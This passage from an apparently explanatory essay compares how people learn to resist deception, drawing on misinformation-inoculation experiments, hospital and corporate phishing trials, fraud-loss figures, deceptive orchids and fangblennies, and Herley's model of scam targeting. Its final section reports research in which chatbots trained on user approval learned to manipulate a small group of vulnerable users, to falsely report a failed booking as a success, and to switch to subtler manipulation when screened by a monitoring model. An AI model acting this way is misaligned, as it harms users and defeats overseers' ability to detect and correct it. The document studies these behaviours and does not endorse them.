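Some psychologists say they already have such training. They call it inoculation because, like a vaccine, it exposes people to weakened examples of manipulation so that they can resist the real thing. The best-known version is the online game *Bad News*, in which the player runs a fake news operation for about 15 minutes. Players gain followers by impersonating people, stirring up emotion, deepening divisions, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling, and they lose if their credibility falls to zero. A shorter game, *Go Viral!*, does the same for false claims about COVID-19.

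Early studies found that players rated fake news as less reliable after the game than before. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham noticed that some of these studies had also collected ratings of true news but left them out of the main analysis or did not report them. They obtained the raw data from five papers and calculated discrimination and doubt separately.

Their measure of discrimination uses the whole rating scale. Players rated each item from 1 to 7, and every point on that scale can serve as a threshold with its own rate of hits and false alarms. Plotting these pairs of rates gives a curve, and the area under it equals the chance that a player rates a random true item above a random false one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Their measure of doubt runs from −1, for someone who believes everything, to 1, for someone who believes nothing.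 These are the results of three experiments that had a control group:

| Experiment | Group | Discrimination, before and after | Doubt, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *Bad News* | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| 2020 | Control | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| 2021, first | *Bad News* | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| 2021, first | Control | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.21, −0.14 |
| 2021, second | *Bad News* | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.05, 0.20 |
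| 2021, second | Control | 0.71, 0.71 | −0.01, 0.03 |

The games clearly made players more doubtful but barely changed their discrimination. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham pooled all the experiments, the games increased doubt by 0.41 standard deviations more than the control activities did. They increased discrimination by only 0.08 standard deviations more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

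Greater suspicion alone could explain the improvement in the largest study, which seemed to be an exception. Discrimination among 13,564 *Bad News* players rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but they rated only two true items, which were obviously reliable, and three false ones, which were harder to judge. Players who had only become more suspicious would mark down the doubtful items and leave the obvious ones alone, which would look like better discrimination. The study also had no control group.

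These measures don't distinguish between two ways the extra doubt can arise. Players may demand more evidence before they believe a story, or every story may seem less credible to them. Either way, readers believe an honest newspaper less. The remedy could differ, because a good source will satisfy someone who demands more evidence but may not convince someone to whom everything looks false.

Two years later, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and short videos consistently improved participants' ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more doubtful overall. Sander van der Linden, a leading proponent of inoculation, was one of the researchers.

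A third analysis mostly supported the critics. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 30,530 people from 30 experiments in a network meta-analysis, which uses shared control groups to compare treatments that researchers never tested side by side. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but no better at telling true from false. Prompts to think about accuracy changed neither how strict people were nor how well they told true from false.

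### What could explain the conflict

The analyses disagree partly because they differ in sample size. In the pooled estimate by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, the uncertainty around the gain in discrimination runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, so they could have missed a modest real benefit. Sun, Bai and colleagues had 30,530 participants, but only some received inoculation because the analysis covered several kinds of intervention. All 37,025 people in the analysis by Simchon and colleagues came from inoculation experiments, so it could detect smaller gains. But lack of data can't explain why Simchon and colleagues found no extra doubt when the other two analyses did.

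The choice of experiments may matter more. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford, a psychologist who followed the dispute, notes that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. He praises the new analysis for its open data and for setting its methods in advance, but says that pooling the experiments would not remove a flaw they all shared. For instance, if the false items carried clear but unrealistic signs of falsehood, participants could learn to spot those signs without getting much better at detecting misinformation elsewhere.

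Suppose, for example, that a game teaches players to distrust emotional language. If the experimenters' false headlines are full of outrage and their true ones are dry, players will get better at telling them apart. But if a test includes angry true headlines and dry false ones, the same lesson will make players reject honest reports and accept calm lies, which are easy to write with AI. They would make different mistakes, without getting better at telling true from false.

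Stafford also counts the three-country experiment as independent evidence against inoculation. This overstates its relevance, because the experiment tested fact-checks, tips and news coverage, and compared average ratings instead of using signal detection measures. It is good evidence that warnings can spread doubt, but it provides little evidence about games in which people practise.

By June 2025, Pfänder and Altay, who are outside the dispute, had reanalysed individual ratings from experiments on warnings, labels and media literacy, mostly by other groups. In slides from that month, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, they concluded that it was not yet clear whether such interventions help people tell true information from false or just make them more sceptical.

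Inoculation probably makes people somewhat better at telling true stories from false ones when the later falsehoods resemble the practice examples. Whether it also makes them more doubtful in general seems to depend on how the training works, particularly on whether they practise on true stories as well as false ones.

### Feedback, money and genuine examples

The game *Bad News* shows players many ways to mislead but gives them little practice at recognising honest reporting. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added that practice in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. After the game, players rated headlines and chose which manipulation technique, if any, each one used. They then learned whether the headline was real or fake and whether they had judged it correctly.

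In two laboratory experiments with 512 people in total, players who got this feedback were better at identifying both false and real news a week later than players who had only played the game. Four tests inside *Bad News* and a similar game, *Harmony Square*, also favoured feedback, mainly because players recognised more real news as real. Those four are weaker evidence because the researchers compared people who played at different times instead of assigning them at random. The team included developers of the games, so they were reporting that their own original design could be improved.

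Sun, Bai and colleagues found no clear benefit from feedback, which may mean that it helps most after people have learned what to look for. Payment was the only treatment in their analysis that improved discrimination without making people stricter. Participants must therefore have already had some skill that they didn't use until they had a reason to. This is encouraging for detecting fraud, where people have their own money at stake, but less so for detecting a fake war video, which viewers lose nothing by believing.

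Tests of training about generative AI are still few and small, but the best of them fits this pattern. Kamali and colleagues trained intelligence analysts on labelled images, and the analysts improved mainly by recognising more real photographs as real. Like the players who got feedback, they had seen examples they knew were genuine, which a general warning doesn't provide.

Simply labelling content as AI-made seems to work more like a warning. Pfänder and Altay included an experiment by Altay and Gilardi (2023). According to its title, people are sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines are true or human-written. The label describes how a story was made, but readers treat it as a sign that the story is false.

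Advice can also point people towards honest sources. Pfänder and Altay cite a 2024 study by Altay, De Angelis and Hoes, which found that tips promoting reliable news improved discernment and increased trust in traditional media. Following such tips doesn't require people to find a flaw in a message, and neither does phoning the bank about a doubtful email.

### Being warned and being deceived

Whether deception limits itself depends on what people learn from encountering more of it, but most of these experiments tested what people learn from being warned about it. The lessons can differ because a warning describes the danger in general terms to people who have lost nothing, while victims know which message harmed them and what they lost.

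| Research | What participants experienced |
|---|---|
| Pfänder and Altay | Neither: they judged news without a warning or a staged deception |
| The three-country experiment | A warning, tips or a fact-check |
| *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect* | A warning, a false article, or a false article and its correction, in separate groups |
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham; Simchon and colleagues | Training on examples of manipulation |
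| Leder and colleagues | Training, then feedback on their own mistakes |

Only *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect* compared a warning directly with exposure to a falsehood. Some participants read an article that denied human responsibility for climate change or claimed that a small elite controls the media to manipulate the public. Like those who read the warning, they then rated true headlines as less credible than the control group did. But nobody had told them that the article was false, so their lower ratings could mean that some of them believed it, rather than that they had learned to be wary of deception. This explanation is more likely because the effect came mainly from the climate article, which contradicted the headlines that followed.

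A further group read the same false article and then a fact-check that exposed it. Their experience was the closest to being deceived and finding out, and they rated the true headlines about the same as the control group did. This hopeful result only hints that people who learn exactly what was false need not start doubting everything else. On climate change, the correction also supported the headlines, which could have hidden any increase in general suspicion.

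Evidence on repeated exposure is less encouraging, as it suggests that seeing more false news makes people more reluctant to believe any news, whether true or false. Pfänder and Altay cite an experiment by Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) in which people who saw a higher proportion of false news trusted the media less and became more sceptical when judging news. Of these studies, this one is the most relevant to mimicry theory's prediction because it concerns how common falsehoods are rather than how strongly people are warned about them.

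In the adviser experiments by Jones and colleagues, deception followed by feedback also made people more sceptical without making them better at telling honest advice from deceptive advice. But those participants could direct their distrust at one adviser, while a general warning about AI gives people no specific source to distrust. The American participants' extra doubt wore off within a week of seeing two posts, but people who read about AI fakes every few days may receive the next warning before the effect of the last one has faded.

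## What decades of spam and phishing show

Office workers get far more practice with deception than volunteers in an experiment do. For more than twenty years they have received phishing emails, which pose as messages from a bank, an employer or a colleague to obtain passwords or money. Many employers also send harmless imitations and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Employees who click learn immediately that they were deceived, which happened in few of the experiments on warnings. If people learn to resist deception when it is common, email should be one of the easiest places to see the effect.

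### Eight months of test emails at a hospital

The most detailed trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical organisation. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 19,789 employees responded to imitation phishing emails in 2023. In each of eight months, every employee received one of ten emails, and those who clicked on its link failed the test.

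The organisation had assigned everyone at random to one of five groups. In four groups, a click opened a lesson, either a page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions. Some lessons were general and others explained the email the employee had just fallen for. In the fifth group, a click opened an ordinary error page, so those employees did not learn that they had failed a test.

On average, the groups assigned to lessons clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the group that saw the error page. The choice of email made a much bigger difference, as the results for six of the ten emails show.

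| Subject of the email | Clicked, error-page group | Clicked, lesson groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Nearly a third of the people who received the fake vacation policy fell for it, whether or not they had been trained. Fewer than one in fifty fell for the email about an Outlook password. Staff may have learned from years of real phishing to distrust password requests without becoming warier of messages that a personnel office might send. If so, they learned to avoid one kind of lure, much as the great tits learned to recognize particular printed insects.

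By the eighth month, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to click, the figure would have been nearly two-thirds, so the failures were not confined to a few gullible people. Hundreds of employees who had not fallen for any of the first seven emails fell for the last one.

### Why the lessons taught so little

An employer that teaches only those who click reaches few people at a time. In a typical month about 10 per cent of the San Diego staff failed, and the rest received no lesson, whether they had recognised the email as fake or had been too busy to open it. The gain of 1.7 points is therefore an average over many people who had not yet seen a lesson as well as those who had, and probably understates the effect on the second group.

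Most of those who saw a lesson ignored it. Employees completed only 24 per cent of the sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees completed repeat lessons about as often as first ones, so they did not seem to be tired of them. Ho and colleagues think it more likely that people treat security as secondary to whatever they are using the computer for.

Employees who had completed an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to fail a later phishing test than those who had received one but not finished it. For an email that would otherwise fool 12 per cent of people, that would reduce the share to about 10 per cent. The lesson may have taught them something, but careful people may also be more likely both to finish lessons and to check links.

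Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because employees who finished the plain page of advice showed no such advantage, and carefulness should have helped them too. But the interactive lesson took more effort to finish, since employees had to answer every question to reach the final button. Fewer employees finished it, and those who did may have been unusually careful. Separating the two explanations would require a trial in which randomly selected employees had to finish the lesson.

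All staff must take an annual general security course that heavily emphasizes phishing, but it had no visible effect either. Those who had taken it in the previous month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

### When a lesson makes people less careful

An earlier trial suggests that training can do harm. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021, *Phishing in Organizations*) sent 14,733 employees of a large company eight imitation phishing emails each over 15 months. Half the employees saw a voluntary training page if they fell for an email, for example by entering their login details. That half clicked 3,593 times in total, compared with 3,087 for the other half.

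One possible reason is that the page gave employees a false sense of security. In interviews for a later study at a Swiss company, some people said they had mistaken the tests for real attacks and thought the training page meant the IT department had stopped one. They wrongly concluded from this feedback that a careless click does no harm.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, also found no sign that people generally learned from their mistakes. They sent 17 test phishing emails to 19,341 employees of an American university between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. After allowing for those differences, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click and the lesson it triggered made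 the next click 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely.

The increase was larger when the next email used similar methods of persuasion, even though learning from the first email should have helped most in that case. It largely disappeared after lessons on how to report a suspicious email or how such messages play on emotion. Clicks and lessons were not assigned at random, so the estimates depend on how well the statistical analysis corrected for that.

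In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 people at a financial technology firm, where training came before the test instead of after a mistake. They compared lectures, lectures with interactive exercises, and no training. Neither kind of training had a significant effect on clicking or on reporting the email. But only 462 people went untrained, too few to reveal a benefit as small as the one in San Diego. The difficulty of the email again mattered more than training. Click rates rose from 7 per cent for emails with obvious flaws and little relevance to people's work to 15 per cent for emails with few flaws that fitted their work well.

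The main evidence for learning comes from employers' records. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* (2019) covers 95 test campaigns at six institutions. The median click rate was 25.1 per cent in an institution's first five campaigns and 13.4 per cent after its tenth. Learning could explain the difference, but so could a change in the test emails, and the study had no untrained group for comparison. In San Diego, switching from a test email about the vacation policy to one about the Outlook password would have cut clicks by 94 per cent, even if employees had learned nothing.

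### A reminder instead of a lesson

If few people read the lessons, any benefit must come from something else. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* by sending three imitation emails to 4,554 employees of the Swiss company over about six weeks. Some of those who failed saw a training page. Others received a "deterrent" email the next morning, copied to their manager, saying that they had failed and that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A third group received both, and a control group received neither. The table shows how many of those who failed at least once entered login details in two or all three tests.

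| What followed a failure | People who failed | Fell for two | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Deterrent email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The deterrent didn't explain how to recognise phishing, but it worked at least as well as the training, and people who received it clicked on fewer later links than those who saw the training page. In interviews, even employees who had failed repeatedly said the page had told them nothing new. Lain and colleagues concluded that training helps by reminding people to be alert, not through what it teaches.

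The numbers behind this are small, since 7.9 per cent was ten people and 0.7 per cent was one. The deterrent was a threat as well as a reminder, so the trial can't show which of the two changed people's behaviour. It does show that people who find out they were deceived are less likely to be deceived again soon afterwards, whereas the group that heard nothing had no reason to change.

The effect of reminders wears off. *Phishing awareness and education*, by Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, describes earlier research in which the benefits of an awareness programme were still measurable after four months but not after six. This may partly explain why the two trials by Lain's group disagree about training, since the later one tested people every few weeks and the earlier one only about once every two months.

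People who are looking for phishing can recognise much of it. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants who labelled emails as phishing or legitimate mistook 25.3 per cent of the phishing emails for legitimate ones and 11.2 per cent of the legitimate ones for phishing. That gives a discrimination, d′, of about 1.9, roughly midway between the poor and the good receiver in the theoretical examples. At work, people seldom use this skill because they open email to deal with its contents, not to judge whether it is real.

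Workplace trials record how often employees click on phishing emails but not how often they ignore genuine ones, so they can't show whether employees have become better at telling the two apart or just more suspicious of email in general. The studies that counted only rejected falsehoods have the same limitation.

### When phishing becomes common

Laboratory experiments can vary how common phishing is, as a test of mimicry theory requires. In *Hacking The Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock had people handle 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the emails. According to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), the participants were 30 students who had brief training and knew that the study was about phishing, but not how many attacks to expect.

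In a small experiment, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1 per cent of the emails, a case of negative frequency dependence in people. Each person met only three attacks at the 1 per cent rate. The result also leaves open whether people who meet many attacks become better at recognising them or just suspect more of their mail.

Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) tested how the frequency of phishing during practice affects people's later judgements. Participants judged ten emails, two of them phishing, then practised on 40 more, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were phishing. They learned after each practice email whether they had been right, and finally judged another ten, again with two phishing emails. Those who had practised with more phishing caught more of it in the final test, but they also wrongly rejected more genuine emails. Frequent phishing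 had made them stricter, as the threshold formula predicts, so part of the added protection came from rejecting more emails of both kinds.

A computer simulation of memory suggests why. In *Modeling Phishing Susceptibility as Decisions from Experience*, Cranford, Singh and colleagues built a program that compares each new email with stored examples and gives it the label of the most similar ones. The program has no built-in knowledge of forged addresses or other warning signs, but it reproduced the judgements of 298 people fairly closely, because the more phishing examples it had stored, the more often a new email matched them.

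The simulation matched people's behavior only when it began with as many memories of phishing as of genuine mail. When it began with mostly genuine mail, as in a real inbox, it accepted too many emails as genuine. Cranford and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected phishing because they were in an experiment. If so, people at work are more trusting than laboratory results imply.

Practice can also improve discrimination if the feedback explains enough. In *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023), some participants learned only whether each answer was right, while others received detailed feedback, which made them better at telling phishing from genuine mail. How often phishing appeared instead changed how readily participants called any email phishing. People also encounter phishing at some frequency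 in their own inboxes, but they seldom get detailed feedback there.

### What filters do that learning does not

Most email users never see phishing and spam (unsolicited bulk email) as often as participants in these experiments did, because software removes much of it first. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people become worse at catching the remaining attacks as filters make attacks rarer.

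We can use the threshold formula to estimate how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 phishing emails and 4,000 genuine ones are sent to people whose ability to tell them apart matches that measured in NEST-Phish. A filter stops 96 per cent of the phishing emails and none of the genuine ones. Assume that falling for a phishing email does four times as much harm as acting on a genuine one does good, and that people adopt the best threshold for the mail that reaches them.

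| | Phishing emails that reach people | Phishing emails that succeed | Genuine emails people reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a filter | 1,000 | 171 | 684 |
| With a filter | 40 | 31 | 16 |

The paradox is that each phishing email that arrives is about four and a half times as likely to succeed with the filter as without it. But far fewer succeed in total, and people reject hardly any genuine mail. A filter can thus reduce deception while leaving honest senders better off, which human caution alone cannot do. Real filters also make mistakes, and Lain and colleagues note that operators often set them to let doubtful messages through to avoid blocking too many genuine ones.

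The San Diego hospital's security team had to exempt the test emails from Microsoft's filter so that they would reach the staff. In each of two months, the team set up the exemption wrongly for one group of about a thousand people, and the filter quarantined nearly all the test emails sent to that group. One software setting therefore protected almost everyone in these groups, while months of lessons lowered click rates by less than two percentage points. This comparison somewhat overstates the filter's advantage, because a security company's stock test emails may be easier to recognise than a new attack.

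Filters can also help people judge the emails that get through. In the 15-month trial, some employees saw a short notice above each imitation email saying that it looked suspicious. They clicked 1,427 times, while a group of about the same size that saw no notice clicked 3,964 times. A longer notice that listed the reasons for suspicion did no better. Unlike a general warning about phishing, these notices identified which email to distrust. But they appeared only on imitation emails, so the trial didn't test how people would respond if the software often flagged genuine mail.

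Human learning still helps, because defenders can use people's reports to decide what to block. Over the 15 months, only 29 per cent of the participants reported any email, yet staff reports revealed hundreds of real phishing campaigns that the company had not seen before. Employees reported the test emails quickly enough to suggest that a company could detect a new campaign within minutes. At the financial technology firm, Rozema and Davis found that in 36 to 55 per cent of the combinations of email and training type, someone reported the email before anyone clicked. One alert employee can thus protect colleagues who would not have recognised the attack, whereas a fish that notices a fangblenny has no similar way to remove it from the reef.

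Some defences don't depend on how convincing a message looks. Mail systems can check whether an email came from a server that the supposed sender has authorised. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that researchers recommend two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. A password manager compares web addresses, so it doesn't fill in the password on a perfect copy of a bank's page at the wrong address. These defences should keep much of their value when AI writes the message, though they don't stop someone from persuading the victim to send money.

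Nobody has run a large email system without filters for comparison, so it is hard to say exactly how much credit filters deserve. But people learning to ignore spam did not make it disappear. *Hospitals' Cybersecurity Culture during the COVID-19 Crisis* reports that in April 2020 Google was blocking more than 240 million spam messages a day about COVID-19 alone. Spam is so cheap to send that it can be profitable even if very few people respond. Its share of all email is therefore a poor measure of human learning. That share includes messages that filters stop, so it can stay high even if people see little spam, and it does not show how people treat the spam they do see.

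### What fraud losses can show

Victims' losses measure harm more directly, and they are still rising. Americans reported losing about $20.9 billion to online scams and other cybercrime in 2025, according to FBI Internet Crime Complaint Center figures in TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026). Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives a record $15.9 billion for reported scams. The FBI's total includes scams as well as other cybercrimes, so the two figures can't be added together or compared as estimates of the same thing.

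Rising losses rule out the most hopeful view, that experience has already made fraud unprofitable in general. They don't show that people have learned nothing, because a total of this kind depends on four quantities:

reported losses = attempts × success rate × average loss × share of losses reported

Reported losses can therefore set records even while the success rate, the only one of the four that negative frequency dependence concerns, is falling.

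The totals are also a poor guide to email fraud in particular. Stone (2026) reports in *Crypto Scam Statistics 2026*, using FBI figures, that $11.37 billion of the losses in 2025 involved cryptocurrency. Fake cryptocurrency investments accounted for $7.23 billion of that in 61,559 complaints, or about $117,000 each. A few thousand losses of that size can change the national total more than millions of people learning to delete fake parcel notices.

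The FBI recorded 22,364 complaints of scams involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, about 4 per cent of all losses reported to it. These figures are not a reliable measure of how much fraud uses AI. Victims can mention AI only if they know or suspect that the fraudster used it, and they are less likely to suspect it when a cloned voice is more convincing. Others may blame AI for a scam that a person carried out without it.

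The share of losses that victims report is the least certain quantity. IC3 collects complaints that people choose to file, and TechSpot says most online fraud goes unreported. The wider estimates in the two headlines, $150 billion and more than $500 billion a year, are so far apart that a large change in fraud could go unnoticed. A campaign that persuaded more victims to report fraud would raise the reported total even if fraud was falling. IC3 also warns on its home page that scammers are impersonating it, and says it never contacts people directly for information or money.

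Shame keeps some victims from talking about what happened, which limits what other people can learn from their experience. Fortune's article describes a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings to a scammer and was too ashamed to tell most of his family.

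## How deceivers adapt when people grow wary

Fraud losses can rise even as people learn to spot fraud, partly because fraudsters adapt. When one kind of message stops working, they can disguise it differently, aim it at people who don't yet recognize it, or send so many that a tiny success rate is still profitable. Companies that sell AI assistants also adapt to their users, but unlike anonymous fraudsters, they need those users to come back.

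### Changing the disguise

About a third of orchid species deceive the insects that pollinate them, most often by looking as if they hold nectar when they don't. Many of these orchids vary in colour within a single species, and the biologist Heinrich suggested that this stops bees from learning which flowers to avoid.

Aguiar, Giurfa and Sazima (2020), in *A cognitive analysis of deceptive pollination*, tested this idea on stingless bees in Brazil. They made artificial flowers in the colours of a nectarless orchid that ranges from white to purple. Each bee made ten visits to a patch where grey flowers held sugar water and flowers of one orchid colour held plain water. By the end, nearly all the bees flew straight to the grey flowers.

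The researchers then removed the sugar and let some of the bees choose between the colour that had disappointed them and another orchid colour. Of the bees that had learned to avoid white, 78 per cent chose purple, and of those that had learned to avoid purple, 83 per cent chose white. The bees had correctly learned to avoid one empty flower, but most then chose another. When the researchers added lilac, which lies between the two colours, bees trained to avoid one extreme mostly avoided lilac as well, and 69 per cent chose the opposite extreme. A new disguise therefore works best when it differs enough from the last one that the receiver doesn't connect them.

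In another test, bees that had always found sugar in uncoloured flowers came back to find every flower coloured and empty. When the flowers were all one colour, the bees tried an average of 2.6 and gave up after 26 seconds. When half were white and half purple, they tried 5.2 and stayed for 110 seconds. Variety doubled the bees' mistakes, although they still left in the end.

Variety helped the deceptive flowers much less when the bees had a reliable alternative. When the bees could choose between grey, which had always held sugar, and an orchid colour they hadn't been trained on, 82 to 88 per cent chose grey. A bee that knew one rewarding colour didn't have to recognise every deceptive one. Phoning the bank protects a customer from fake emails in the same way.

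Studies of wild orchids give Heinrich's idea little support. Braunschmid and Dötterl (2020), in *Does the Rarity of a Flower's Scent Phenotype in a Deceptive Orchid*, collected the scent of 106 lady's slipper flowers in two Austrian populations. They calculated how much each scent differed from the others nearby and later checked which flowers had set fruit. Flowers with rare scents were no more likely to set fruit than the rest. Only one of the earlier studies they review found an advantage for the rarer form, and it used artificial plots of yellow and purple orchids.

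An orchid benefits from extra bee visits only if they lead to more seeds, just as a fraudster benefits from extra clicks only if they lead to more money. So fruit is still relevant here, although Aguiar and colleagues object that it is a poor measure of what bees choose because it also depends on water and nutrients. The laboratory results show that variety can slow learning, but they don't show that this benefits the deceiver.

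An orchid may not need variety if inexperienced bees keep arriving. Tuomi, Lämsä and colleagues (2015), in *Pollinator Behaviour on a Food-Deceptive Orchid Calypso bulbosa and Coflowering Species*, watched bumblebee queens in northern Finland, where this orchid flowers in late spring. The queens usually tried one to three of its flowers before leaving. That is often enough for pollination, because a bee needs to visit only two flowers, one to pick up pollen and one to deliver it. About 7 per cent of 812 queens resting on willows carried the orchid's pollen. In ten populations studied over three years, an average of 60 per cent of the flowers set fruit. A deception can persist even if everyone sees through it after two or three encounters, as long as newcomers keep arriving. People going online for the first time, or using their first AI assistant, could likewise give deceivers a steady supply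 of inexperienced targets.

Fangblennies can change their disguise within an hour, much as a fraudster might pose as a bank one week and a parcel company the next. National Geographic's *Fake cleaner fish dons multiple disguises* describes an experiment in which Cheney caught 34 fangblennies and kept each one alone. Within 60 minutes, all those disguised as cleaner wrasse had lost their wrasse colours. When Cheney added a young cleaner wrasse, a third of the fangblennies took on wrasse colours, but adding other kinds of fish had no such effect. On the reef, fangblennies also come in olive, brown and orange, each matching a different fish that they swim among. In the experiment, the presence of a cleaner wrasse prompted the disguise, and nothing in the results suggests that fangblennies switch because their victims have become wary.

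Senders who use AI can vary their messages far more than any of these animals can vary their appearance, because each recipient can get a different text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this weakens fraudsters' old trade-off between sending one crude message to many people and writing carefully to a few. The paper also notes that employers spent decades teaching staff to look for spelling mistakes, generic greetings and awkward phrasing, which AI-written messages seldom contain. Like the bees that learned to avoid white, staff who rely on these clues can miss deceptive messages without them.

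In the San Diego hospital's phishing tests, the choice of email mattered far more than training, which suggests that deceivers could gain a lot by choosing better messages. The emails came from a training exercise, so the tests don't show how well AI would choose a subject.

Fraudsters can vary the wording of an email more easily than what it asks for, because the fraud usually needs the victim to send money or reveal a password. The bees avoided lilac after learning about white because the two looked alike to them. Similarly, someone who has learned never to pay because of an unexpected message can apply that lesson however the message is worded, including to well-written messages that a check for bad grammar would miss.

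### Choosing whom to deceive

An email that offers a share of millions hidden in Nigeria strikes most people as absurd. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that the absurdity helps the sender. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply begins a correspondence that takes a lot of work, which is wasted if the person becomes suspicious and backs out. The absurd story discourages such people from replying, so those who reply are unusually likely to pay. A more believable email would attract more victims, but also so many doubters that the fraudster would earn less.

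In Herley's model the fraudster, like the receiver in signal detection theory, must set a threshold. The fraudster judges how promising each person looks and pursues those who look promising enough. Let *d* be the share of people who would pay if pursued, *G* the net gain from each of them and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who doesn't pay. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

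For example, if one person in 100 would pay, *G* must be more than 99 times *C*. Otherwise the fraudster has to be selective and will miss some people who would have paid.

The first two rows of the table come from Herley's own example. The third applies the same model to a fraudster who can pursue people at a tenth of the cost, perhaps because an AI system writes the replies. In every row, the fraudster has a 90 per cent chance of ranking a randomly chosen payer above a randomly chosen non-payer.

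| Would pay if pursued, per 10,000 people | *G* ÷ *C* | People pursued | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 2,460 | 818 |
| 100 | 9 | 163 | 34 |
| 100 | 90 | 1,750 | 80 |

If people learn and only a tenth as many would still pay, the number of victims falls by a factor of 24, not ten, because pursuing doubtful prospects is no longer profitable for the fraudster. Each person who becomes wary therefore also protects some who have not. Cheaper correspondence partly reverses the fall in victims. In the third row, the fraudster pursues almost 11 times as many people as in the second and finds more than twice as many victims, although the public is just as wary.

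If replying takes almost no effort, the fraudster also has less need for an absurd story to put off doubters, so this argument implies that scam emails will become more believable. People used to dismissing "Nigerian prince" emails may be badly prepared for these, because the emails they learned from were designed to make sceptical people lose interest.

Herley's evidence for the fraudsters' reasoning is indirect. In one online catalogue of such emails, 51 per cent mentioned Nigeria and another 34 per cent mentioned other West African countries, which would be an odd choice if the fraudsters wanted to be believed. But they may be copying old texts that once worked, and Herley's figures for how many people would pay are assumptions.

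The model suggests that wary people can do more against fraud by replying to a scam email than by deleting it, because a long correspondence with someone who never intends to pay wastes the fraudster's time. Some people, known as scam-baiters, reply for this reason. They would achieve much less if the fraudster's replies were automated.

Fraudsters can also target people because they have been deceived before. Herley suggests that victims of a Nigerian scam may be more likely than others to fall for a second scam that offers to recover their lost money. Whatever they learned from the first scam then has to protect them against a story written for people in their position.

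### AI models that learn whom to mislead

An AI model can learn to choose whom to deceive without anyone intending it. Developers often train assistants on human approval, for instance by having people rate answers and adjusting the model to produce more of what they rated highly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when the approval comes from the users themselves. They trained a small Meta model, with other AI models playing the users.

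In one experiment, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as taking drugs. Some approved when it encouraged them to give in, while the rest approved of sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users approved of encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged the harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others sound advice.

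Selecting targets this way makes it harder for people to learn from each other. If 98 users in 100 get good advice, they can honestly recommend the chatbot, and the other two users' complaints look like exceptions. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2 per cent of users.

In another experiment, a chatbot tried to book tickets for users, but the booking system failed. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In response, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of their trips, which was harder to detect.

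Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, who revealed enough about themselves for the chatbot to tell them apart. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked what a model learns when it can't tell which users want flattery. They trained a small Chinese model on conversations with simulated users, up to half of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Then they gave it 1,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The forum's readers had already judged half of the posters to be in the wrong.

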